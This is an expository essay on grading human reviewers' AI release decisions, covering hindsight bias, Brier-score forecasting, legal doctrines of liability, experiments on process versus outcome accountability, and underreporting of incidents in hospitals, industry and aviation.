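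Comparing a reviewer's records can expose mistakes that no single record shows. Suppose a reviewer released one model at a stated risk of 5% and delayed another at 3%, though the losses and the risk after delay were the same. No cut-off justifies both choices. Helzner proposes this kind of check, which tests choices against a stated standard of consistency. It can be done without knowing the results or the correct decisions, but a reviewer who always estimates the risk at half its true level could pass it.

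### What the result adds

Suppose the company released the model and an incident followed. An incident is three times as likely at a 6% risk as at a 2% risk, so the grader's odds that the risk was 2% fall from 4:1 to 4:3. The grader's estimate of the risk rises from 2.8% to about 3.7%. The new estimate matters for the next release, but it doesn't change the grades, because the reviewer could not have used it.

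The result can change the grades when it is evidence of what the reviewer knew or did. Suppose that, according to the record, the team ran a test that catches a certain fault 95% of the time, and the grader is 90% confident that the team ran it properly. The model then fails because of that fault, which had only a 5% chance of getting through a properly run test. The grader's confidence should drop from 90% to 31%, and someone should check the test logs.

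American judges disagreed about this use of results in *Sherrod v. Berry*, a case that the *Columbia Law Review* essay *Hindsight Evidence* describes in detail. A police officer shot a man who had reached into his coat during a stop. The officer described a quick movement, as if for a weapon, but other witnesses disputed this, and the man turned out to be unarmed. The majority of a federal appeals court held that the jury should not hear that he was unarmed, because the officer had not known it. The dissenting judges thought this fact could help the jury decide how the man had moved and whether to believe the officer.

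The essay's own test is whether one side's account makes the result more likely than the other's does, which is the likelihood ratio again. It concludes that courts should consider results more often than they do. Sanchirico's *Finding Error* (2003) similarly complained that legal writers had failed to distinguish hindsight bias from rationally using a result as a clue to what somebody believed.

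A sensible rule for companies is that a grader who has learned the result may change a grade only by naming a new fact that the reviewer knew or should have found out at the time. For example, the grader could cite two failures in the logs that were missing from the record, but not the fact that an incident later occurred.

### Scoring the forecasts

Graders have to judge most of a record by opinion, but they can compare its probabilities with what happened. The usual measure is the Brier score. For an event that either happens or doesn't, it adds the squared error in the probability of "yes" to the squared error in the probability of "no". If the forecaster gives the event a probability *p*, the score is

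- 2(1 − *p*)² if the event happens
- 2*p*² if it does not

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who is certain and right scores 0, one who is certain and wrong scores 2, and one who says 50% scores 0.5 either way. Some people count the error for only one of the two possible outcomes, which halves all these numbers.

If the true probability is *q*, the expected score is

2(*p* − *q*)² + 2*q*(1 − *q*)

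The second term depends only on the event, so the forecaster can't change it. The first is zero when *p* equals *q* and positive otherwise. A forecaster who wants the lowest expected score should therefore state the probability they believe.

For rare events, though, the score hardly distinguishes good forecasters from bad ones. If the true risk of an incident is 2%, a forecaster who says 2% will score only slightly better on average than one who says 6%.

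| | Forecaster who says 2% | Forecaster who says 6% | Advantage of saying 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No incident (98% of cases) | 0.0008 | 0.0072 | 0.0064 |
| Incident (2% of cases) | 1.9208 | 1.7672 | −0.1536 |
| Average | 0.0392 | 0.0424 | 0.0032 |

The better forecaster's advantage averages only 0.0032 per forecast, and one incident erases the lead from 24 quiet releases. The standard deviation of the advantage is about 0.022, seven times its average. The standard error of the average over *n* independent forecasts is 0.0224/√*n*, so the average advantage reaches two standard errors when *n* is 196. A company with four major releases a year would need 49 years to make that many forecasts. Even then, the worse forecaster would have the better score about 4% of the time.

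A different scoring rule wouldn't help. The same comparison takes about 286 forecasts with the logarithmic score, which uses the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

Companies can learn much faster from events that happen more often. If the true probability is *q* and the worse forecaster says *b*, the number of forecasts needed is 16*q*(1 − *q*)/(*b* − *q*)². When *q* is 20% and *b* is 60%, again three times too high, only 16 forecasts are needed. So a company should ask reviewers for many forecasts of frequent intermediate events, as the organisers of forecasting tournaments do. Reviewers could forecast whether users will get round a safeguard within a month, whether a fix will pass its retest, or whether outside testers will find a serious fault that the company's own testers missed.

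This works only if mistakes about frequent events are larger in absolute terms. Telling 24% from 20% would take 1,600 forecasts. The company should also compare people only on the same events, because an honest forecaster averages a score of 0.02 on events with a 1% chance and 0.5 on events with a 50% chance. Someone who predicts retests well may still be bad at predicting disasters.

### How courts judge decisions

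Courts have long had to judge decisions that turned out badly. In many countries, the law allows judges to consider only what a defendant could reasonably have known at the time (Roese and Vohs, 2012, *Hindsight Bias*). Judges and juries must therefore ignore what they have learned in hindsight (Rachlinski, 2000, *A Positive Psychological Theory of Judging in Hindsight*, first published in 1998).

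In his other article from 2000, Rachlinski describes two ways courts deal with the problem. One is to keep out later information. Courts don't let an injured person use the defendant's later repairs as evidence of carelessness, and they reject claims of negligence or fraud that rest only on a bad outcome. The other is to apply a standard that existed before the event. For example, a doctor who followed prevailing medical custom is not liable for malpractice.

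A standard set in advance can also make people too cautious. In eighteenth-century England, trustees who invested other people's money could avoid liability by choosing from a list of approved investments, which at first contained only government bonds. If they bought anything else and it lost money, they had to make up the loss. Rachlinski reports that trustees therefore tended to choose safe investments with low returns.

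American courts give company directors much more freedom. Under the business judgment rule, they presume that directors were informed, acted in good faith and honestly believed that the decision was best for the company. *Why agents need discretion* (Engert and Goldlücke, 2013) explains that courts review how directors reached a decision only to a limited degree, and refuse to judge the decision itself. For example, Disney's compensation committee approved the main terms of Michael Ovitz's contract as president in a one-hour meeting that also covered other business. He left after fourteen months with $130 million. The courts found that the process fell far short of best practice, but held no director liable.

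The *Citigroup* case shows why judges are wary of hindsight. Shareholders sued after the bank lost heavily on subprime mortgages. They said the directors had ignored warnings, including a 2005 newspaper column about a housing bubble and the bankruptcies of several lenders. These look like obvious warnings to anyone who knows about the 2008 crisis. Chandler (2009), in *In re Citigroup Inc. Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, dismissed every claim except one about the departing chief executive's pay. Troutman's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses Claims for Breach of Fiduciary Duty* (2009) quotes his view that the shareholders were trying to hold directors liable for decisions that, "in hindsight, turned out poorly".

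One justification for the rule is that shareholders usually own many companies, so they want each one to take worthwhile risks. This reasoning doesn't carry over well to AI safety, because people harmed by an incident may not share in the gains. The rule also concerns directors' liability to their own company, so it is a poor model for judging harm to anyone else.

Accident law is a closer comparison. Under a negligence rule, which is a form of process accountability, people who cause harm pay only if they took too little care. Under strict liability, a form of outcome accountability, they pay for any harm they cause, however careful they were. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) shows that when only the injurer can affect the risk, both rules give people a reason to take proper care, but negligence leads them to do too much of the risky activity. For example, careful drivers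 who never have to pay for accidents will make trips that matter little to them, even though every extra mile adds some risk to pedestrians.

The same can happen with AI releases. Suppose a developer takes proper care with each model, which reduces the risk of an incident to 1% and leaves an expected harm of 1 unit per model. One more model would earn it 0.6 units. Under negligence, it pays nothing for incidents because it took proper care, so it releases the model even though the expected harm is greater than the gain. Under strict liability, it would expect to pay 1 unit and would drop the model. Similarly, a company that grades each release separately could give all of them top marks while releasing too many. To avoid that, it also has to review the decision to build another model.

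Shavell's argument assumes that the parties are risk-neutral and that the legal system costs nothing to run. He proves that no liability rule based on care and harm gives both sides the right incentives when victims can also affect the risk. Courts generally use strict liability only for activities that are dangerous and uncommon, a restriction that Shavell criticizes in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (2018). Strict liability is also a weaker incentive for a company that can't pay for the harm it causes.

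### Where the method fails

Once records affect pay or promotion, people will write them to impress the grader. A reviewer who wants to launch a model can decide first and then find probabilities to support the decision. Suppose the reviewer believes the risk is 6% but writes 3.9%, just below the cut-off. This worsens the reviewer's expected Brier score by less than 0.001, so a bonus for launching would easily outweigh that penalty.

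To make this harder, the company can have a second person estimate the risk from the same test logs without seeing the first estimate. Graders can check a random sample of those logs instead of relying on the reviewer's account of them. They can also give no credit for phrases such as "appears manageable", so that being vague offers less protection. But none of this will reveal the bias if the evidence is thin enough to support both 3.9% and 6% and everyone who makes an estimate wants the launch. In that case, taking away their reward for launching is more useful than improving the form.

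If graders consider only what the reviewer knew, a reviewer can also stay out of trouble by not running a test that might find something. To prevent this, graders can assess the search for evidence, as in the example of the language test, and have reviewers list the tests they decided not to run and why. Delaware's courts have moved in this direction. *A Director’s Duty of Oversight after Marchand in “Caremark” Case* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2022) describes a case about the food company Blue Bell, whose board allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety. The Delaware Supreme Court held that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up reasonable monitoring of the company's central compliance risks.

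Even when graders assess the search, they still can't fairly penalise anyone for missing a test that nobody had thought of. After an incident, the missing test may seem obvious, so hindsight can bias judgments of what the reviewer should have known. Grading the search before the result is known is the best protection, but it works only if the grader can think of the test in advance.

That is a lot to ask, because graders often know less than the people they grade. Suppose that 80% of decisions are good and that a grader misjudges one decision in five, whether it is good or bad. Half of the decisions that the grader marks as bad will then be good ones. Using more graders helps if their errors are independent:

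| Who has to mark a decision as bad | Good decisions among those marked bad | Bad decisions missed |
|---|---|---|
| One grader | 50% | 20% |
| At least two of three graders | 32% | 10% |
| All three graders | 6% | 49% |

A company that penalises people only when all three graders agree that a decision was bad will rarely punish a good decision, but it will miss about half of the bad ones. Engert and Goldlücke reach a similar conclusion about courts. In their model, a manager decides whether to gather information and then chooses between a safe project and a risky one. The court can see whether the manager gathered information, but has only a noisy impression of whether the risk was worth taking. If that impression is noisy enough, the court should penalise the manager for failing to gather information but not for the choice of project.

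This seems to conflict with Holmström's principle that even a very noisy measure deserves a little weight. The difference may be that a manager found liable in their model loses everything the manager can lose, while a company can make the penalty as small as it likes. A doubtful grade could therefore justify a conversation or a slightly smaller bonus, but not dismissal. Where nobody outside the team understands the work, even these responses may be too harsh, and the company has to train or hire someone who does understand it before the grades are useful.

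A mistake that everyone shares is the hardest to correct. Suppose the reviewer and all the graders believe that a model behaves in use as it does in tests. If they are wrong, the record will get top marks and the graders' agreement will be worthless as evidence. Choosing graders from other organisations or asking one person to argue that the assumption is false may help, but people with the same training often make the same assumptions.

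Results are then the best corrective, as long as the company uses them to test its assumptions and not to blame people who were unlucky. Suppose that reviewers estimated a 2% risk for each of 100 releases and that six led to incidents. If the estimates had been right and the releases independent, the chance of six or more incidents would have been about 1.5%. The estimates are probably wrong, even if every record received a good grade. A developer might need decades to reach 100 major releases, so it would have to pool its records with other developers' or test its forecasts of more frequent events in the same way.

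Strict liability has an advantage here, because a company that pays for all the harm it causes has a reason to look for mistakes that no grader or court would recognise. But if the first sign of a shared mistake is a catastrophe, neither liability nor a long record helps, and no way of grading decisions is adequate. The company can only try to break its assumptions in tests first, and hold back any release whose safety depends on an assumption it has not been able to test.

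## Experiments that compare judging by process and by results

Judging people by how they decided protects them from being blamed for bad luck. Psychologists have tested whether it also helps people decide better by giving them the same task and holding some accountable for their process and others for their results. Early experiments favoured process accountability. Later ones found that its advantage depends on the task, and in a ten-month forecasting experiment, people held accountable for results did better.

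### The early case for process accountability

In 1996 Siegel-Jacobs and Yates asked participants to judge other people's attitudes. Some expected to explain how they had reached their judgements, and others were accountable only for how good the judgements were. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared accountability for results alone to shouting at a baseball player to get a hit, which adds pressure but doesn't help the player swing.

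Psychologists often cite this work in favour of process accountability, but Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017) point out in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* that the gains were narrow. Process accountability improved calibration in one experiment and discrimination in the other, but accuracy in neither. Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. They discriminate well if they give higher probabilities to things that turn out true than to those that don't. Participants who had to explain themselves also used irrelevant information more often, perhaps because it gave them more to say.

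By the end of the decade there was enough research for a large review, *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999), which examined when accountability reduces bias, makes no difference or makes bias worse. *Hour of Judgment*, Sluga's dissertation on accountability experiments, explains the conditions that emerged from this early research. Accountability helps most when people know before they see the evidence that they will have to justify their conclusion, and when they don't know what their audience wants to hear. If they know the audience's opinion, they tend to move towards it, because agreement wins approval with little effort. If they learn that they are accountable only after committing themselves, they look for arguments to defend what they have already done.

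In one of Philip Tetlock's early experiments, accountability stopped people from giving too much weight to the first information they received, but only if they knew they would be held accountable before they started reading. A reviewer at an AI developer who knows that the head of safety wants a release is much less likely to benefit from accountability.

Other experiments found that people held accountable for their process searched for information more thoroughly and were less likely to keep investing in a failing project because of what they had already spent. But accountability can also deepen people's commitment to a failing project, although Sluga cites a failed attempt to replicate this effect.

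Patil and colleagues doubt that these experiments show how process accountability works in real organisations. In most of the experiments, participants did not know which methods the evaluator would approve of, so their safest course was to consider all sides carefully. Employees usually do know, so their safest course is to do what the organisation already accepts. Part of the process groups' advantage may also have come from feeling respected. Experimenters usually promised these groups an interview about how they had made their decisions, which suggests an interest in what they thought, while some outcome groups just earned a bonus for good answers.

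Sluga is more hopeful about the gap between laboratories and workplaces. If an arrangement works in experiments and companies don't use it, perhaps they should try it. For example, a company could have reviewers explain their decisions to graders who haven't revealed what they would have decided.

Having to give reasons can also change which option looks best. Patil and colleagues cite an experiment in which people under process accountability fell for the decoy effect, where adding an option slightly worse than an existing one makes the existing one look better. The decoy gives people something to write in a justification, even though it is no reason to prefer that option to its real competitor.

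### Simple and complex tasks

De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, tested whether the advantage of holding people accountable for process rather than results depended on the task. In three studies, participants learned to make judgments from several clues. In the simpler tasks, each clue added a fixed amount to the answer, and participants held accountable for their process judged better than those held accountable for results. In the more complex tasks, the effect of one clue depended on the others, and the advantage disappeared.

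De Langhe and colleagues argue that having to describe a method makes people better at working out what each clue is worth and adding up the total. This helps only when the right answer is such a total. In a complex task, people do better by remembering similar cases, and describing a method does not improve their memory.

Safety reviews often involve complex tasks of this kind. Skill at finding security flaws and access to the internet might each do little harm alone, but a model with both could be dangerous. A reviewer who scores each risk separately and adds up the points could explain the method perfectly and still miss this danger.

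Hoffmann and colleagues used both kinds of task to examine whether justifying a judgement improves it. In their first experiment, 144 people estimated how poisonous imaginary bugs were, on a scale from 0 to 50, from the length of their legs, antennae and wings and the number of spots on their backs. The features interacted, so one more step in the most important feature added about 0.5 to the correct answer for some bugs and 6.4 for others. In the second experiment, with 110 people, the same step always added 4.

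Participants practised on the same 25 bugs ten times and learned the correct answer after each judgement. Those in the justification group also had to explain 20 of these 250 judgements, chosen at random, well enough for somebody else to reproduce them. Everyone then judged new bugs without feedback.

| Typical error on new bugs | Had to justify judgements | No justification |
|---|---|---|
| Features interact (first experiment) | 6.2 | 5.5 |
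| Features add up (second experiment) | 6.2 | 5.8 |

Asking participants to justify their judgements did not improve accuracy in either experiment. In the second, where it should have helped, the results for new bugs were about 11 times as likely if justification had no benefit as if it had one. Participants who gave better reasons were no more accurate than those who gave worse ones. Participants were slightly less confident right after explaining a judgement, so the request did make them think, but apparently not in a way that helped.

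These experiments do not contradict de Langhe and colleagues, because Hoffmann and colleagues compared process accountability with no accountability, not with accountability for results. They suggest that answering for results may make people worse at simple tasks, which would make process accountability look good by comparison. Another possibility is that 20 explanations were too few to have an effect. All the participants earned money for accurate answers, so even those who did not have to justify their answers were accountable for results to some extent.

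Good reasons were not linked to good judgements here, so anyone who grades decision records may end up rewarding people who explain well. But deciding whether to release a model is very different from estimating how poisonous an imaginary bug is, and it depends much more on evidence that a grader can check.

### Ten months of forecasting

Most of these experiments lasted a single session, so participants had little time to learn from their mistakes. A much longer experiment ran from August 2014 to June 2015 in a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity. The 1,850 participants gave probabilities for up to 137 events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June, and could update them until each question closed. Most were well educated, and 39% had taken part the previous year.

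The researchers gave the forecasters in the main experiment a 90-minute online course in good practice. It taught them to look up how often similar events had happened, search for relevant information, update their forecasts and review their mistakes. Earlier versions of the course had improved accuracy. The researchers then randomly assigned the forecasters to one of three systems.

The outcome group was accountable only for accuracy. Its members received a Brier score, the measure of forecast error from the previous section, whenever one of their questions closed, about three times a month. Members of the process group received a monthly score out of 100 for how they worked. The hybrid group was equally accountable for accuracy and process, and its members received both scores.

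Half of the process score came from behaviour that had correlated with accuracy in the previous three years of the tournament. The researchers counted how often participants updated each forecast and how many links they included in their explanations, news stories they opened and analytical comments they wrote. Participants knew roughly how this half worked but not exactly what counted, which made it difficult to game. For the other half, trained forecasters who were not competing with the participants rated their written explanations from one to five. The raters considered how useful each explanation was for their own forecasts and how well it applied the training. About 11 people rated each explanation, and the researchers corrected for harsh and lenient raters. The process group also received examples of good explanations.

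This was a serious attempt to reward good practice, and few companies could test their own guidelines so thoroughly. The researchers expected it to help at first, while people were still learning the task, and to hold them back later. They compared the average forecast of each group:

| Group | Average Brier score | Probability on the correct answer that would give this score | Readings of an explanation that changed the reader's forecast |
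|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.28 | 63% | 8.2% |
| Hybrid | 0.30 | 61% | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.33 | 59% | 10.6% |
| No accountability | 0.41 | 55% | – |

The third column shows the probability a forecaster would have to put on the correct answer each time, on questions with two possible answers, to get each score. For example, always putting 63% on the correct answer would score about 0.28. The difference between the outcome and process groups is therefore modest, but it is unlikely to be due to chance.

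Individual forecasters in the process and outcome groups were about equally accurate on early questions, despite the expected early advantage for process accountability. The outcome group was more accurate on later questions, and its lead in the average forecasts also grew while each question was open. This suggests that people judged by results learned more over time.

Individual members of the two groups differed by only about 0.02 on the Brier score, much less than the groups' averaged forecasts did, and the individual difference was not significant on another measure of accuracy. This may be because process accountability made people think more alike. Averaging forecasts cancels out errors in different directions, but it can't remove an error that everyone makes. If so, a safety team that rewards everyone for the same method could lose more accuracy as a team than its members lose individually.

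In all three groups, forecasters who reported using the recommended practices more often were more accurate. Yet the process group, which had the strongest reason to use them, did worst. Good forecasters may look up more news because they are curious about the answer, and paying people to look up news may not make them curious. Similarly, a company that rewards all its reviewers for doing what its best reviewers do could find that their reviews don't improve.

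Process accountability did help people share what they knew. Readers were more likely to change their own forecasts after reading an explanation from the process group than one from the outcome group (last column of the table). About 85% of these changes were improvements, and a typical change helped the reader by about the same amount for both groups. For every 1,000 readings, explanations from the process group therefore led to roughly 90 better forecasts, compared with roughly 70 for the outcome group.

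Individuals under the hybrid system were about as accurate as those in the outcome group, and their explanations were almost as persuasive as those from the process group. This was surprising given earlier research. Patil and colleagues describe studies of teamwork in which people with two competing goals concentrated on one and neglected the other, and they warn that competing goals can also leave people unable to decide.

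The experiment tested only one version of each system, so better guidelines or more detailed feedback might have helped the process group. The group with no accountability also wasn't a proper control, because the researchers had recruited it separately, mainly through press coverage, and had not trained it. In another part of the study, trained and untrained forecasters who answered for results were about equally accurate, so the lack of training probably doesn't explain the score of 0.41, though other differences between the groups might.

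The groups also received different information. Everyone learned how the questions turned out, but the process group saw its accuracy scores only after the season ended. The outcome group may have done better because it knew its scores rather than because it was judged on them. An employer could test this by regularly giving people their accuracy scores while basing their pay on something else.

### When to follow the rules

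The process group's forecasts may have been disappointing because its members kept to the recommended methods when they should have tried something else. Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017) tested this in *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, using a task where participants predicted uncertain outcomes from several clues. People held accountable for their process followed the rules too closely, and people held accountable for results departed from them too often.

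Suppose a rule for a yes-or-no decision is right 80% of the time and nobody can predict the exceptions. Someone who tries to beat the rule by doing the opposite in 20% of cases will be right only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Now suppose conditions change and the rule becomes right only 30% of the time. Someone who notices the change and always does the opposite will be right 70% of the time.

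Judging people by results therefore has a drawback when the rules are good and the remaining errors are noise, because people waste effort looking for patterns that don't exist, while judging them by process has a drawback when the rules are poor or out of date. In two further studies, Patil, Tetlock and Mellers found that group norms could reduce both problems. Norms focused on oneself made people judged by process less conformist, and norms focused on others made people judged by results less likely to stray from the rules.

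### The dispute over intelligence analysts

American intelligence agencies had to choose between judging analysis by process and by results after they failed to foresee the attacks of 11 September 2001 and wrongly concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Their official standards from 2007 mostly concern process. Analysts must describe the quality of their sources, express uncertainty properly, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternative explanations. The standards also include accuracy, with the caveat that it can be hard to establish.

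*Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) sets out the arguments for and against giving accuracy more weight. One of the strongest objections is that a good warning can prevent the event it predicts. Before 2000, experts warned that many computers would fail because they stored years as two digits. Organisations spent heavily on repairs, little went wrong, and people still argue about whether the warnings were right.

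A reviewer of AI models could easily have the same problem. Suppose the reviewer puts the chance of serious misuse at 60%, the company repairs the model, and no misuse follows. The reviewer's Brier score is 0.72, far worse than the 0.005 of a colleague who saw no danger and said 5%. If the company rewarded the better score, it would reward the colleague, whose advice would have left the fault in place.

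It helps to ask for two forecasts, one for the model as it is and one for the repaired model. Only the second can then be scored against what happens in public use. The company can still test the first by trying to misuse the unrepaired model in a closed environment, although success there doesn't show how many outsiders would have managed it. A prediction can also cause the predicted outcome. For example, Tetlock and Mellers suggest that harsh measures against a group wrongly suspected of supporting the Taliban might turn it into a supporter.

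Analysts whose warnings prove false can also say that they made the right mistake, because underestimating an enemy is much worse than overestimating one. That is a good reason to act on a small risk, but not to describe it as large. Analysts can recommend caution without inflating the probability if the decision record states probabilities and losses separately.

Opponents of outcome accountability add that people will manipulate the measure. Tetlock and Mellers describe managers at H. J. Heinz who got bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year. The managers shifted the timing of shipments and paid for services in advance, which produced steady growth on paper at a cost to the company. Analysts could improve their accuracy scores by adding easy questions, unless the agency compares them only on the same events.

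Supporters of outcome accountability reply that a rough measure of accuracy is better than none, and that process standards are easy to fake. Reviewers who share the same outlook may approve each other's work, and analysts may put more effort into looking rigorous than into understanding the world. Outcome accountability can also protect analysts who disagree with their colleagues, because an unpopular forecast that those colleagues would mark down as careless can still turn out to be right.

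Tetlock and Mellers also warn that more accountability may simply replace one kind of error with another. Suppose safe models average 0 on a test for danger and dangerous models average 2, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. A reviewer blocks every model that scores above a cut-off.

| | Safe models blocked | Dangerous models released |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off of 2 | 2% | 50% |
| Cut-off of 1 | 16% | 16% |
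| Cut-off of 0 | 50% | 2% |
| Better test (dangerous models average 3), cut-off of 1.5 | 7% | 7% |

If the company punishes reviewers after an incident, they may lower the cut-off from 1 to 0. They will then let through far fewer dangerous models but also block half of the safe ones, and the company may believe that its reviewers have become more skilled. The lower cut-off may still be the right choice if incidents are harmful enough. Only a better test, or better use of the existing one, reduces both kinds of error.

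Evidence may not settle such disputes, because people interpret it according to whom they trust. Patil and colleagues describe research in which American managers learned that teachers had responded to outcome accountability by altering test scores. Liberal managers mostly blamed the system and wanted to judge teachers by process instead, while conservative managers mostly blamed the teachers and wanted stricter outcome accountability. When the cheating was by corporate personnel managers who had manipulated figures on minority advancement, liberals and conservatives swapped positions.

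Tetlock and Mellers concluded that nobody could work out the best system for analysts from first principles, and called for competitions between methods of analysis. The forecasting tournament later provided some of the evidence they wanted. That evidence supports giving accuracy more weight for questions that are settled within months, but gives much less support for doing so when the question is whether something unprecedented will happen in the next decade.

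### Which tasks suit which system

People can learn from results only if they get enough of them. Forecasters in the outcome group received scores about three times a month, or roughly 30 times over the tournament. A safety team with a 2% chance of a serious incident each year would take about 1,500 years to have 30 incidents. Judging such a team by its incidents would put it under pressure without giving it the feedback that probably helped the forecasters.

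Process accountability works better when conditions are stable, because a method that worked last year will probably work again. When conditions change, results can show that an established method has stopped working, but they are useful only if they arrive before conditions change again. Both approaches are difficult for AI developers. New models can quickly make a test obsolete, which is a reason not to reward people for following a fixed procedure. But serious incidents are too rare to show which procedure should replace it.

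Process accountability also requires somebody to know what good practice is. If nobody does, it rewards people for following a guess. Prendergast makes a similar argument for paying by results when the employer does not know what the employee should do. The tournament shows that even well-tested guidelines may not be enough, but the guidelines did help people explain their reasoning to each other, which is useful when several reviewers have to combine what they know about one model.

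The size of the possible loss matters because learning from results means making mistakes. A forecaster who wrongly predicted a missile test only received a bad score. If a single mistake could do irreparable harm, an organisation can't let people find out by trial and error which releases are dangerous. It has to judge release decisions before their results are known, even if this makes its staff somewhat slower to find better methods.

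Different parts of the same job can therefore need different systems. Tetlock and Mellers give an example from banking, where a firm limits the risk its traders may take and rewards them for profits within those limits. A trader who makes a lot of money by breaking the limits can still be fired. A safety team could similarly be judged by results on frequent, harmless events, such as whether its fixes pass a retest, and by process on decisions to release a model.

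## Getting incidents and near misses reported

Small incidents and near misses are frequent enough to learn from, but an organisation often finds out about them only because its staff report them. Rewarding a low count therefore gives staff a reason not to report them.

### Fewer incidents or fewer reports

The count that managers see is a product of two numbers:

reports = incidents that occur × share of them that staff report

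Suppose 100 incidents occur in a year and staff report 80 of them. The company then introduces a bonus for low incident counts. The table compares what might follow with what might happen if the company protected people who report incidents.

| | Incidents | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 100 | 80% | 80 |
| Bonus for low counts | 120 | 50% | 60 |
| Protection for people who report | 90 | 90% | 81 |

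Reports fall by a quarter with the bonus, even though incidents rise by a fifth. The company becomes safer with protection, but its number of reports goes up by one.

Staff can also earn the bonus more easily by not reporting incidents than by preventing them. To cut the reported count from 80 to 60 through prevention alone, they would have to prevent 25 incidents, but they could get the same count by leaving 20 more unreported. Unreported faults don't get repaired, so they can cause further incidents.

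A company can estimate what share of incidents staff report by having auditors independently search a random sample of logs. If the auditors find 20 incidents and staff had already reported 10 of them, the reporting rate is about 50%, so 60 reports would mean about 120 incidents. With such a small sample, though, the true rate could be anywhere from 27% to 73%, and the total from about 80 to 220. The estimate also assumes that staff are as likely to report incidents that auditors can find as ones they can't, but someone who wants to hide an incident may also keep it out of the logs.

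### Hospital units that recorded more errors

Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, compared drug errors in eight units of two teaching hospitals, expecting better-led units to have fewer. Trained investigators looked for errors over six months by reading patients' charts, visiting the units and collecting confidential reports. They found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per 1,000 patient days, depending on the unit. Nurses, doctors and pharmacists separately rated their units in a survey.

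The units that rated their nurse managers more highly had more recorded errors, with a correlation of 0.74. Edmondson attributed this to their staff being more willing to report mistakes. A second researcher, who had not seen the error rates or the survey, ranked the units by how openly people discussed mistakes. The ranking closely matched the error rates except for one unit. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said her manager made her feel "on trial".

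Splitting the errors by how investigators learned of them also supports this explanation. The correlation with the manager's coaching was 0.79 for errors known only from voluntary reports, but 0.31 and not statistically significant for errors that also appeared in patients' charts. With only eight units, though, the difference between the two correlations could be due to chance.

Edmondson acknowledged that she could not separate the errors people made from the errors investigators detected, so the better-led units may have made fewer errors than the others, the same number, or more. But a hospital that gave a prize for the lowest recorded error rate could easily have given it to a unit whose nurses were afraid to speak up about errors.

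### Bonuses for low injury rates

Many employers give such prizes. The US Government Accountability Office's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) estimated that 22% of American manufacturers rewarded workers for low rates of reported injuries or illnesses in 2010. Customers may have encouraged this. Among manufacturers that did contract work, 38% of those whose customers asked for injury rates before signing had such a scheme, compared with 13% of the others.

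BP's Texas City refinery also tied bonuses to low injury rates. In March 2005 an explosion there killed 15 workers and injured 180. An independent panel later found that workers had feared reprisals for reporting risky conditions. A refinery can therefore reward low injury rates while its workers are afraid to report dangers, though this case doesn't show that the bonuses caused the silence or the explosion.

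Experts told GAO that group bonuses are especially likely to discourage reporting. If each member of a team of 20 gets $100 for a year without a reported injury, a worker who reports a sprained wrist loses $100 and costs the other 19 members $1,900 in total.

The direct evidence that bonuses discourage people from reporting injuries is weaker than the argument that they do. GAO found only two studies that tested whether safety incentives affected reporting, and neither found an effect. Only one of them examined bonuses for low injury rates, and it relied on nurses' impressions of how often their colleagues reported injuries. Three other studies found that incentive schemes reduced injuries, but they did not measure the schemes' effect on reporting, so some of the reduction may have come from injuries going unreported. Researchers rarely have access to the medical records they would need to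 check this.

Comparisons between separate records show that many injuries go unreported. *Construction Workers' Reasons for Not Reporting Work-Related Injuries* (Moore, Cigularov and colleagues, 2013) summarises research by Tahira Probst and others at a construction site for a large semiconductor factory. Probst's team compared the injuries in the official safety log with those reported to the site's insurance programme. The log omitted more of these injuries at companies with a poor safety climate, where workers thought safety had a low priority. Comparing companies by the log would therefore have made those with a poor safety climate look safer than they were relative to the others.

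Moore and colleagues also asked 135 unionised plumbers, pipefitters and steamfitters whether they had ever failed to report an injury at work, and 36 said yes. These workers could give several reasons:

| Reason for not reporting | Workers (out of 36) |
|---|---|
| The injury was small | 26 |
| Pain is a natural part of the job | 17 |
| Fear of not being hired again | 9 |
| Fear of losing the current job | 8 |
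| Wanting the safety bonus | 5 |
| Fear that a new safety rule would make the job harder | 4 |

Only 22% of the workers who received the survey returned it, so the figures may not be typical. But they suggest that abolishing a bonus would remove only one of several reasons workers don't report. For example, in a survey of hotel cleaners that Moore and colleagues cite, 43% of those who had not reported an injury said reporting it would have been too much trouble.

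The US workplace safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), has been more permissive about these bonuses since October 2018. In 2012 it called them potentially retaliatory, and a 2016 rule was meant to put that view into law, according to a commentary on Mondaq. Stille (2018), in *Clarification of OSHA's Position on Workplace Safety Incentive Programs*, told inspectors that an employer may withhold a bonus because of a reported injury if it has taken adequate precautions to make employees feel free to report. A written promise not to retaliate may not be enough when the bonus is large. Stille suggested that employers also reward people for identifying unsafe conditions, train them in their right to report, and measure their willingness to report.

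OSHA was stricter with employers in its Voluntary Protection Programs, which exempt workplaces with exemplary safety systems from routine inspections. It banned them from basing bonuses on injury rates in 2011, and extended the ban to a similar programme for small employers in 2013. Occupational Health & Safety's *VPPPA Endorses OSHA Changes to Voluntary Protection Programs* (2026) reports that OSHA has since revised the manual for the Voluntary Protection Programs, effective June 2026.

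The 2018 memo always allows rewards for reporting near misses or hazards, but an employee paid per report can file trivial ones. A company can limit this by rewarding only reports that lead to a repair, though it then needs someone to judge fairly which reports deserved one.

### Protected reports in aviation

Aviation offers a way to encourage reports without paying for them. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude by mistake may be the only person who knows why it happened. The American Aviation Safety Reporting System gives the pilot a reason to explain:

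1. The pilot sends a report to the space agency NASA, which runs the system but has no power to punish pilots. Controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report too.
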